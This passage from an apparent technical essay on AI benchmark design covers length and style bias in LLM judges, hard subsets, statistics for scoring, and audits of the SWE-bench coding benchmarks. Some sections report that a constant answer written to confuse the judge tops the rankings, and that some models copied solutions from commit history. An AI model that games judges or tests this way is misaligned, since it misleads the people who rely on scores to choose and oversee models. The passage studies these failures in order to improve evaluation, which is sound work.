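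They also tested two simpler corrections. Length normalisation divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length between the model's answers and the baseline's. Length balancing calculates one win rate for instructions where the model's answer is longer and another for those where it is shorter, then averages the two.

| Metric | Correlation with Arena | Sensitivity to the prompt | Points gained by cutting answers |
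|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Length balancing is the most similar to using length bands and by far the easiest to manipulate. Even if only a few answers are longer than the baseline's, they determine half of the score, and the developer can choose which answers those are. Length control is the best of the four on the first two measures, but normalisation is harder to manipulate.

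### Style control on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran Chatbot Arena at the time, introduced a similar correction in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method, which adds four style features to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = logistic(β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The features z compare the two answers on length in tokens and on the number of headings, bold passages and lists. (The γ here are style coefficients and have nothing to do with AlpacaEval's γ for instructions.) The length feature is

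z₁ = (length of A's answer − length of B's answer) / (sum of both lengths)

Because of the division, z₁ measures the relative difference in length. For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, z₁ is 0.02, but for 40 and 20 tokens it is 0.33. If γ₁ were 0.6, an answer twice as long as the other would gain 0.2 in log odds, so it would win 55% of votes between two equally strong models. The fit would attribute those extra votes to length, and the ranking uses only the strengths β.

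AlpacaEval estimates the effect of length separately for each model, while Arena uses the same coefficients for all models. Sharing coefficients should make it harder for a developer to manipulate the correction with one model's answers, because those answers are a small share of the data. But a model whose long answers are useful then gets the same length penalty as one that pads its answers.

In 2024, style control moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had by far the largest effect of the four style features.

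Arena still uses this approach. Its open-source ranking software, *Arena-Rank*, includes an example that computes the style-controlled ranking, and Arena publishes that ranking for text models as a dataset. andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that the dataset lacked Gemini Flash 3.5, which was in the website's top ten, and the maintainers then updated it by hand.

Arena has since added terms for two other biases, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier replies.

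The changelog's entries from April to October 2026 don't show how far style control moves any current model. Readers can't infer this from the 2024 shifts, because the effect depends on how much the competing models differ in style. If all the leading models now write equally long and heavily formatted answers, the style features are close to zero in every contest between them, and style control would hardly change their order, even if voters like length as much as ever.

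A regression can correct only for the features it includes. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* notes that newer models seem more emotionally expressive, and extends the method to emoji and positive or negative tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that controls for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) investigates undisclosed private testing of models, which no style term can correct for.

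### Plain right answers against polished wrong ones

Style control corrects for style after people have voted. A more direct test changes an answer's style while keeping its content fixed. Researchers have run this test on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. A reward model that gives longer answers higher scores because of their length can teach a chatbot to write longer answers.

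*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is such a test, with 1,327 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has a right answer and a wrong one, both written in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with formatting. In the chat part, the concise right answers average 40 tokens and the formatted ones average 423. A reward model passes a comparison if it gives the right answer the higher score.

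Three right and three wrong versions make nine comparisons per prompt, which form three groups:

- **Easy:** the right answer has the more elaborate style (three comparisons).
- **Normal:** both answers have the same style (three comparisons).
- **Hard:** the wrong answer has the more elaborate style (three comparisons).

The hard group consists of items where the shortcut "prefer the more elaborate answer" favors the wrong answer. In one example, the right answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a reward model scored it 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66.

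These are some of the results from 2024, where chance is 50%:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Gap (easy − hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 56.2 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −11.9 |

The Skywork model had the highest average of nearly 40 models, but it scored slightly below the 50% expected by chance on the hard comparisons, and 28.4% on those in mathematics.

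SOLAR had the highest hard score in the top 20, but its negative gap suggests that it leans towards plainer answers, so it isn't necessarily the best judge of content. A model that always chose the plainer answer would score 100% on the hard comparisons and 0% on the easy ones. The hard score is therefore only meaningful alongside the easy and normal scores. The normal score is the better guide to whether a model recognises the right answer, because style can't help there.

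The versions may also not be fully comparable. GPT-4o produced the concise answers by summarising the detailed ones, and a summary of a mathematical solution may leave out steps that a careful judge would want to see.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) measures something different from RM-Bench. It groups its 1,865 prompts by skill, such as factual accuracy or following precise instructions, not by style. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so chance is 25%. The best model in the paper's main results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1%, and the older Skywork model from the RM-Bench table scored 73.1%.

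Reward models have improved since 2024, but RewardBench 2 can't show whether their style bias has shrunk. Researchers still use RM-Bench, which can show this. For example, *AdaJudge* (2026) evaluates reward models with its easy, normal and hard scores. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses RewardBench 2 to test language-model judges.

### A constant answer at the top of the ranking

Zheng and colleagues tested AlpacaEval and two similar benchmarks with a null submission, which gave the same irrelevant text in reply to every instruction. They wrote the text to confuse the judge, without using the benchmarks' instructions.

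| Benchmark | Constant answer | Best model as of October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate | 86.5 | 57.5 |
| AlpacaEval, raw win rate | 76.9 | 51.3 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

(The AlpacaEval figures for the best model cover only results that the organisers had verified.)

Length control made the result worse by raising the constant answer's win rate 9.6 points, because the answer was short. It raised the win rate of an earlier version even more, from 59.5% to 76.8%. The regression estimates how a model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's, but that estimate is meaningless for a text that answers nothing.

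Even the raw win rate was far above the 51.3% of the best verified model, so the main weakness was in the judge. Entrants can manipulate a judge through the text they submit, and a length correction works only if the judge's preferences are otherwise meaningful. Short texts that praised themselves or asked for a high mark won less than 1% of the time, so a judge that resists obvious tricks may still be vulnerable to others. Zheng and colleagues tried rewording the judge's instructions and filtering out improbable text, but neither defence was sufficient.

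These results are for judges from 2023 and 2024, and this particular text may not work on newer ones. Benchmark designers need a separate check that an entry answers the questions at all. A person who read a few of the constant answers would have noticed immediately that they did not.

### When length is part of the quality

The main objection to length control is that a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains an explanation or a warning that the short answer lacks. Li and colleagues concede that their analysis can't rule this out. They give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

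The regression can't show whether the length correction is fair. In the earlier worked example, the model won 50% of the time with 100 extra words and 60% with 500. The judge may just like long texts, or the additional 400 words may have contained explanations that readers needed. The corrected win rate is 41% either way because the data are the same, but the correction is fair only in the first case.

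The correction can also overrate models that write short answers. It raised GPT-4's win rate from 15.8% to 30.2% by giving it credit for longer answers it had not written. If GPT-4's short answers omitted useful material, some of that credit was undeserved.

Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one wants to compare models at equal length. Part of their justification is that anyone can make a model more verbose with one sentence in the prompt, and most readers of a ranking want to know about the model, not the prompt. This is a good argument against rewarding length that a user could get just by asking, but it is weaker when one model's longer answers add useful content and another's add only padding.

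When a reward model tested on RM-Bench prefers a long wrong answer to a short right one, merit can't explain the choice, so at least part of the preference for elaborate answers is bias. But RM-Bench tests reward models, so we can't use it to measure how much of Arena voters' preference for length is bias.

Li and colleagues hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Formatting is easy to randomise because software can remove headings and bold type without changing the words, but length is harder because making an answer meaningfully longer also changes what it says.

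*Style Over Substance* proposes that judges rate qualities such as factual accuracy separately, with a ranking for each, instead of giving a single overall preference. This significantly improved evaluations by language models, especially on factual accuracy, but didn't significantly improve those by crowd workers.

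## How should a secondary metric be computed, reported and used in a ranking?

A hard subset yields several different numbers, and they can disagree about which system is better. Let a be a system's accuracy on the items where the shortcut works, and h its accuracy on the hard subset. The usual candidates are:

| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Hard-subset score | h |
| Gap | a − h |
| Worst-group accuracy | the lowest acc(g) over all groups g |
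| Pair accuracy | share of pairs in which both answers are right |
| Score above a baseline | overall accuracy − accuracy of a partial-input baseline |

In the example with 1,000 texts, 850 follow the length rule and 150 conflict with it. Each pair here matches a positive text with a negative text of the same length, and the baseline is the length rule, which scores 85%. The next table adds three useless systems to System A, which follows length, and System B, which ignores it:

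| System | Overall | Hard subset | Gap | Worst group | Pairs | Above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: long means positive | 85 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: ignores length | 80 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 64 | −5 |
| Coin flip | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 25 | −35 |
| Inverted rule: long means negative | 15 | 100 | −100 | 0 | 0 | −70 |
| Always "positive" | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −35 |

(B's pair accuracy assumes that its mistakes are independent of each other.)

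The inverted rule has the best hard-subset score but gets only 15% of all texts right. A system can end up like this by overcorrecting, as BERT did with passive sentences.

B and a coin flip both have a gap of zero, so the gap can't distinguish them. An entrant can also close the gap by doing worse on the other 850 items.

Worst-group accuracy and pair accuracy both rank B first and the two length rules last, so they are the best single metrics in this example. But they also give 0% to the program that calls every text positive, which doesn't use length, so a low score on either isn't enough to show that a program relies on length.

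The score above the baseline puts A ahead of B, because a system that uses a good shortcut can outscore one that does the task imperfectly. A better baseline is each system's own score when it is given only the word count. B would then have to guess, so seeing the text adds 30 points to its score, while A's score doesn't change. The comparison of scores with and without video on VSI-Bench worked the same way.

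The simplest solution is to publish a and h, along with the number of items used to compute each. Readers can then calculate the gap and the overall accuracy.

A measure of evenness has the same weakness as the gap. Uzunoğlu and colleagues call theirs Harmony. For k groups, where group i has a share w(i) of the items and μ is the overall accuracy, they compute

K(i) = exp(−((acc(i) − μ)/b)²)

p(i) = w(i)K(i) / Σ w(j)K(j)

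Harmony = −(1/log k) × Σ p(i) log p(i)

where b sets how quickly a group loses weight as its accuracy moves away from the average. For the two groups of texts here, A scores 0.27 and B scores 0.61. B doesn't score 1, although it is perfectly even, because the groups differ in size. The coin flip also scores 0.61.

### How precise is a score on 150 items?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a benchmark as a random sample from all the items it could have contained. For an accuracy s on n independent items,

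standard error = √(s(1 − s)/n)

95% interval = s ± 1.96 × standard error

With 150 items and 80% accuracy, the standard error is 3.3 points and the interval is 80 ± 6.4. B's overall accuracy, based on 1,000 items, has a margin of 2.5 points. The margin on B's gap is 6.9 points, nearly all of it due to the 150 conflicting items.

Whether these margins matter depends on the claim. AI 800-3, a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark (benchmark accuracy) from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions (generalized accuracy). If B always gives the same answer to the same text, its benchmark accuracy on the 150 items is exactly 80%. The margin of 6.4 points applies to the claim that B can handle conflicting texts in general.

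The formula is unreliable for small subsets. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against it for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items, and reports that bootstrap intervals, which resample the data, also do poorly. For B, the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 72.9% to 85.6%, close to the formula's. A gets none of the 150 right, so the formula gives a margin of zero, which would mean A could never get a conflicting text right. The Wilson interval for A runs from 0% to 2.5%.

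The items may also not be independent. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about the same passage, and when Miller accounted for this, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Hard sets made from templates have the same problem. If a model treats all the pairs from one template alike, HANS is little more informative than a set of 30 items, one per template.

Worst-group accuracy also tends to underestimate a system's true accuracy on its worst group, because taking the minimum favors groups that scored low by chance. For example, if a system's true accuracy is 80% in all four groups of texts, two of which have only 75 items, its lowest measured accuracy will average about 76%.

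### Comparing systems on the same items

Suppose one system's true accuracy is 80% and another's is 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an unpaired comparison needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

items per system. With 150 items, the difference would have to be about 14 points.

An unpaired comparison uses only the two totals. A paired comparison uses the difference between the systems on each item, so an item that both get right, or both get wrong, contributes no difference. Miller writes the variance of the average difference as

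[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n

The covariance is large when the two systems tend to fail on the same items. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the number of items needed falls from 1,090 to about 550.

For example, suppose that B gets 120 of the 150 conflicting items right and a new system, D, gets 108, a difference of 8 points. An unpaired comparison has a margin of error of 9.6 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But if the two systems disagree on only 24 items, with B right on 18 and D right on the other 6, a paired comparison has a margin of error of 6.3 points, and the difference is statistically significant.

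Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured paired errors for over 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as that of one model's score. On 150 items, a difference of about 6.4 points would therefore be significant.

Wang's rule reflects how similar today's language models are to each other, and it does not hold for A and B. Their mistakes are unrelated, so pairing does not reduce the error of their five-point difference in overall accuracy. Pairing may often help less than the rule suggests when comparing a system that uses a shortcut with one that doesn't, which is the comparison a hard subset is meant for.

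Language models add another source of noise, since they can answer the same question differently each time. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces it. Wang illustrates the combined benefit on HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 problems, for a model with 50% accuracy:

| Comparison | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged | 8 points |
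| Paired | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged | 2–4 points |

Averaging doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which items happen to be in the subset. Miller also advises against reducing noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, because this can change the score being measured.

Once models solve some of a small benchmark's problems and fail others, the ordinary statistics apply, even if the problems are hard. Some designers think a small benchmark is acceptable if its problems are hard enough. Wang agrees to the extent that solving one important open problem would be convincing.

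A leaderboard compares many systems at once, which makes false positives likely. Twenty equally good systems form 190 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would find a false difference in nine or ten pairs on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired and clustered methods to any number of models by fitting one statistical model to all the scores.

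### Rules for combining the two metrics

A competition with overall accuracy as its primary metric and the hard-subset score as its secondary metric could rank its entries in at least five ways:

| Rule | A | B | Coin flip | Inverted rule | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by overall accuracy, publish h beside it | 85 | 80 | 50 | 15 | A |
| Use h only to break ties | 85 | 80 | 50 | 15 | A |
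| Require h of at least 60% | out | 80 | out | 15 | B |
| Average overall accuracy and h | 42.5 | 80 | 50 | 57.5 | B |
| Rank by the lower of the two | 0 | 80 | 50 | 15 | B |

**Publishing both** leaves A in first place. Careful readers will notice its 0%, but an entrant who only wants to win still has an incentive to use length. This rule suits a benchmark that people use to choose a model, because they can decide for themselves how much the conflicting items matter.

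Using h only as a **tie-break** changes little. If a tie means identical scores, the tie-break will rarely apply. If a tie means a difference too small to be significant, X can tie with Y and Y with Z even though X clearly beats Z. In both cases, entrants have a reason to improve h only if they expect a close finish.

**A minimum** of 60% on conflicting texts removes A, but entrants have no reason to exceed that score unless doing so also raises their overall accuracy. Because of sampling noise, a system whose true accuracy on these texts is 65% would also fail a 150-item test about one time in ten.

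Averaging overall accuracy and h ranks B first but the inverted rule second. The conflicting items count in both metrics, so their weight rises from 15% to 57.5%. An entrant who can't do the task would score highest by submitting the inverted rule.

Averaging a and h instead avoids this. A system that follows length on a randomly chosen share q of the texts and inverts the rule on the rest has a = q and h = 1 − q, so its average is 50% for any q. With this average, no strategy based only on length can score above 50%, while B still scores 80%.

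**Ranking by the lower score** also holds length-only strategies to 50% or less. It encourages entrants to improve whichever score is lower, even if the other falls somewhat. The drawback is noise, because a system that is weaker on conflicting items is ranked on those 150 items alone. For B, the average of a and h has a margin of about 3.5 points, compared with 6.4 for h alone. I would therefore rank by the average and publish both scores, unless the organisers know that the texts in actual use will have the same link between length and label. In that case, overall accuracy is the right measure.

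Publishing the component scores behind an average lets readers see when a rank depends on a single test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index, after finding that some models had copied solutions from a project's commit history. Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro but between 64 and 84 on the other tests. After the replacement, its index score rose from 65 to 76, ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73.

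### Weighting every item by difficulty

Instead of splitting the items into two groups, a leaderboard can give each item its own weight. Mishra and Arunkumar (2021), in *How Robust are Model Rankings*, did this for ten models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. One of their metrics, WSBias, starts from the share of simple classifiers that get an item right, much as AFLite does. A high share means that the item is easy and may contain a shortcut, so the item gets a low weight W. The score is

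score = 100 × Σ K × W / Σ d × W

where K is a reward d for a right answer and a penalty e for a wrong one. Their main results use seven equally large groups of items, with d = 1 and e = −1.

Ten models were trained on short reviews by experts and tested on longer ones by ordinary viewers. Under the first metric, eight of them ranked differently than they did by accuracy. Under WOOD, which gives more weight to items unlike the training data, nine did. Under a third metric, which weights items by the model's confidence, six changed rank, but only by swapping places with adjacent models.

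Mishra and Arunkumar also report that WSBias scores were 25% to 63% below accuracy with one way of measuring bias and 11% to 40% below with another. They conclude that accuracy had inflated the models' performance, but the penalty alone produces drops of this size. With d = 1 and e = −1, the score equals twice the weighted accuracy minus 100. System B is equally accurate on easy and hard items, so its weighted accuracy is 80 under any weighting, but its score would be 60, a drop of 25%. The changes in rank are better evidence, because this penalty lowers scores without changing their order.

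The weights are also questionable. On the easiest group of reviews, RoBERTa-Large scored barely above zero and the two BERT models did no better, so they got only about half of these reviews right. Items that are easy for simple classifiers were evidently not easy for these models. One of the proposed schemes also sets an item's weight to 1 divided by the share of simple classifiers that got it right, so the weight is undefined when all of them got it wrong.

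Mishra and Arunkumar intended the weights to be adjustable so that a buyer could choose them to suit an application, which is a good use for them. In a competition, however, the organisers would have to choose one weighting from many, and that choice could decide the winner.

### Recovering the original score from a harder set

More conflicting items would make h more precise, but a test set with extra hard items no longer shows how a system does on the ordinary mix. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (2023), show how to get that score back. They divide the items into bins of similar difficulty, measure the accuracy in each bin, and weight the bins by their shares of the original data:

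original accuracy = Σ (original share of bin) × (accuracy in bin)

This works only if the items in each bin of the harder set are a fair sample of the original items in that bin. Suppose a test has 500 conflicting texts and 500 others, both drawn at random from a larger pool of texts like the original ones. A scores 50% on this test, but the formula gives 0.85 × 100% + 0.15 × 0% = 85%, which is its original accuracy.

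They tested the method on image datasets, using the average error of earlier models as the measure of difficulty. They trained networks on harder versions of each dataset, then compared the recovered scores with the networks' measured scores on the original data:

| Dataset and network | Score on harder set | Recovered | Measured on original |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, convolutional network | 69.1 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
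| MNIST, simple network | 70.9 | 83.6 | 84.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, simple network | 57.3 | 74.3 | 75.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, simple network, hard items balanced by class | 65.4 | 78.8 | 75.0 |

The first three recovered scores are within a point of the measured ones, but the last is nearly four points too high. In that version, the designers chose equal numbers of hard items from each type of clothing, so the items in a bin were no longer typical of items at that difficulty. Sets like HANS don't meet the condition at all, because their items were never part of the original data.

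If 500 of the 1,000 test texts were conflicting, B's margin on h would fall from 6.4 points to 3.5, while the margin on its recovered overall accuracy would rise only from 2.5 to 3.0. This is a worthwhile trade, but finding 500 conflicting texts means labelling about 3,300.

### What to settle before the results arrive

Organisers should fix the hard subset before they see any scores. Suppose they try 20 unrelated features on a system that uses none of them, and test each gap at the 5% level. The chance of finding at least one significant gap is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If they use a filter to choose the subset, they should also plan the random-removal control in advance.

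They should also fix the thresholds, including the length that counts as long, the minimum score and the largest gap they will treat as negligible. A gap that isn't significantly different from zero may still be large, so a claim that a system has no gap needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the gap's whole confidence interval lies within limits set beforehand. B's measured gap is zero, but the 90% interval usual for such tests is ±5.8 points, so 150 conflicting items are too few to show that its gap is under 5 points.

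*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such limits together with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Any difference between them must be noise, so the test can reveal error bars that are too narrow. The paper cites a finding by Messing (2026) that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

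The definition of the subset can be public, but the test items and their answers should stay hidden. Whether a text conflicts with the length rule depends on its label, so an entrant who knows the definition still can't pick out the conflicting texts without doing the task. An entrant who has the items can train on them. NIST's new evaluation programme keeps its datasets inaccessible to model developers for this reason, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* (2026) reports. Outside researchers can contribute datasets, and NIST tests leading models on them. Organisers may also want to release a few example items to show entrants what the subset tests.

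### Audit trails for leaderboards

Hidden items make it harder for outsiders to notice a faulty benchmark. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". A published score would come with:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- any requirements that the tests assume but the tasks don't state
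- what the organisers did to limit leakage into training data
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score, if part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest

His main case is SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix real problems in open-source software and the project's own tests grade the fix. OpenAI introduced it in August 2024, but stopped endorsing it in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

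The Decoder describes how OpenAI reached this estimate. An automated screen flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents examined each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decisions, rejecting 200. Five software developers reviewed the same cases separately and rejected 249. In one broken task, the description specified a single space but the hidden test required two. Other tests accepted incomplete solutions.

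The best model had solved 587 of these 731 tasks, or 80.3%. If 200 tasks are broken, its score on the other 531 could be anything from 73%, if it solved every broken task, to 100%, if it solved only 56 of them. Only the results for individual tasks can narrow this range, and Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published its finding without labelling individual tasks. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the second score he asks for.

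A second score can reveal a shortcut when the labels exist. Ganhotra cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who compared models' performance on the problems in two coding benchmarks that most resembled their training data with performance on those that least resembled it. The gap was 32% to 62.5%, and the shortcut was earlier exposure to similar problems.

One review rejected 200 tasks and the other rejected 249, so the cleaner subset depends on who reviews the tasks. An audit trail should record who the reviewers were and how often they agreed. Here, the two reviews agreed on 74% of the flagged tasks.

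Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks. In its GPT-5.5 announcement, OpenAI reported 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without saying what the benchmark contained or how anyone had checked it. A company can reasonably keep such tasks secret to prevent leakage and still publish the number of tasks, the review procedure and the error bars. It could also give outside reviewers confidential access to the tasks, or release them with their labels once it retires the benchmark.

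## When does a hard subset mislead?

A system can fail an item because its answer is wrong or because the answer key is wrong, so a subset of items selected because systems failed them includes both kinds.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 items, 30 of them mislabelled, and a filter model gets 10% of the 970 sound items wrong. It also fails all 30 mislabelled items, because its answers there don't match the key. The hard subset then has 127 items, and 30 of them (24%) are mislabelled, compared with 3% of the whole set. If e is the share of wrong labels in the whole set and q is the filter's error rate on sound items,

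share of wrong labels in the hard subset = e / (e + (1 − e)q)

A more accurate filter raises the share of mislabelled items in the hard subset. If the filter errs on 2% of the correctly labelled items, 61% of its hard subset is mislabelled, but if it errs on a third of them, the share falls below 9%. This is one reason to prefer a limited model as the filter.

Wrong labels can also cause a score gap that looks like the result of a shortcut. In the first example, a perfect system would score 100% on the 873 easy items and 76% on the 127 hard ones, a 24-point gap, without using any shortcut.

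Some items have no clearly right label. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most speakers of US English would say no, but some pedants and regulators have argued that it does. Bowman and Dahl also cite a finding that 20% of the items across several entailment datasets are significantly ambiguous. A model can learn from the training data which answer annotators usually give to such items, and can then outscore any single person without understanding the sentences better.

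### The SWE-bench Verified audit

In coding benchmarks, the tests act as the answer key, so a test that rejects a correct fix has the same effect as a wrong label. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every issue they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 problems (59.4%).

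In 49 of the 82, the tests required details of the original programmer's solution. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct fix that names the function differently fails. In another 26, the tests checked things the description leaves out. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. The other seven had miscellaneous flaws.

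The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models had failed. It audited 138 of the 500 problems (27.6%) and found 82 flawed, or 16.4% of the full set. That figure is a minimum, since the audit didn't cover the other 362. Even 16.4% is a lot for a benchmark that experts had already reviewed. In 2024, three engineers independently checked each of 1,699 candidate problems to produce these 500.

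If nobody could solve the 82 problems honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best published score at that point. Scores on the flawed problems can also reflect prior exposure to the answer more than programming skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly specify, and the model's written reasoning cited the parameter from a later version of the software.

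### Repairing a benchmark before choosing its hard items

An audit that covers only the items models fail will miss most tasks whose tests are too weak, because weak tests let bad solutions pass. Such an audit tends to raise scores, because it removes undeserved failures but leaves undeserved passes in place.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, used two audits on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI had estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken. One audit compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, without running anything, and flagged 161 tasks. The other examined the failures of four agent configurations and flagged 54, including 39 that the document comparison had missed. The audit of failures alone would have missed 146 of the 200 tasks flagged in total.

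Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours judging the flags. They corrected faulty instructions but did not change tests to match them, since that would change what the benchmark measures. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the reference solution, wrote a solution from the corrected text alone. The correction was kept only if that solution passed the hidden tests. After a final review of the whole set, Dan and colleagues had repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642.

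Some tasks looked hard only because they were defective. In one, the agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The instructions led agents to report "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". No configuration had solved the original task, but all five systems in the comparison solved it once the instructions mentioned the missing step. Among 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every original configuration had failed 18, and all the frontier systems now solve 15.

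The new version has a Hard split of 51 tasks. A task became a candidate if at least two of five model families failed it, and experts removed three of the 54 candidates. For every remaining task, the reference solution passes, an empty submission fails, and at least one tested system has solved it.

| System | All 642 tasks | Hard split |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9 | 90.2 |
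| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9 | 58.8 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 87.2 | 52.9 |

These checks are much stronger than selection by failure alone, but 39 of the 51 tasks had their instructions edited after selection. Models may have failed some of them because of defects that no longer exist, so the split, where Opus 5 solves 50 of the 51 tasks, may now be easier than its selection rule suggests.

Astra and Gemini are tied on the other 591 tasks, but on the Hard split Astra solves 46 and Gemini 30. Gemini may lack an ability that the Hard tasks require. But if Gemini was one of the five families, some of the 21 Hard tasks it fails may be in the split because it failed them.

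### Filtering against one model

A filter's own mistakes define its hard subset, so the filter scores zero on it by construction. Other models suffer to the extent that they make the same mistakes. Suppose the filter gets 900 of 1,000 correctly labelled items right, and the hard subset is the 100 it gets wrong:

| Model | All items | Wrong on the hard subset | Hard-subset score |
|---|---|---|---|
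| The filter | 90% | 100 | 0% |
| A relative that shares half its mistakes | 90% | 50 | 50% |
| An unrelated model | 90% | 10 | 90% |
| A new version that corrects half its mistakes | 95% | 50 | 50% |

The first three models are equally accurate, but their hard-subset scores range from 0% to 90%. The unrelated model makes 90 other mistakes, but these are on items outside the subset and don't affect its score. The new version is the best of the four, but its hard-subset score is 40 points lower than the unrelated model's.

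Bowman and Dahl argue that filtering encourages researchers to build models that are "different without being better". For example, a developer could avoid the data used to pretrain the filter model so that the new model makes different mistakes. They also point out that filtering removes examples testing abilities the filter model already has. If a new model has lost one of those abilities, its score on the hard subset won't show the loss.

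Experiments by Phang and colleagues support the first concern. They found that AFLite lowers scores most for models built on the same pretrained network as the filter. They also looked at ANLI and AdversarialQA, two datasets whose writers tried to fool a particular model. When the target model was stronger, the items were harder for all models, but the target model's score fell disproportionately. Having people write the items doesn't remove the bias if a model decides which ones to keep.

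Designers can reduce the bias by filtering with several unrelated models, as in the SWE-Bench Pro Hard split. They can also leave the filter models and closely related models out of the ranking, and publish each model's score on a random sample next to its score on the hard subset. In the example above, a random sample would show that the unrelated model is no better than the filter.

Bowman and Dahl would rather keep the ordinary mix of items and make the test set larger and more carefully labelled. When scores are high, the test set may have to be much larger. An improvement from 80% to 81% removes a twentieth of the errors, as does one from 98% to 98.1%, but they say that detecting the second takes about a hundred times as many items. The formula for unpaired comparisons gives a factor of only 12, from about 25,000 items per system to about 300,000, because scores near 100% also vary less.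 Few benchmarks can collect enough items by either estimate, which explains much of the appeal of filtering.

### A dataset can pass the test and still contain shortcuts

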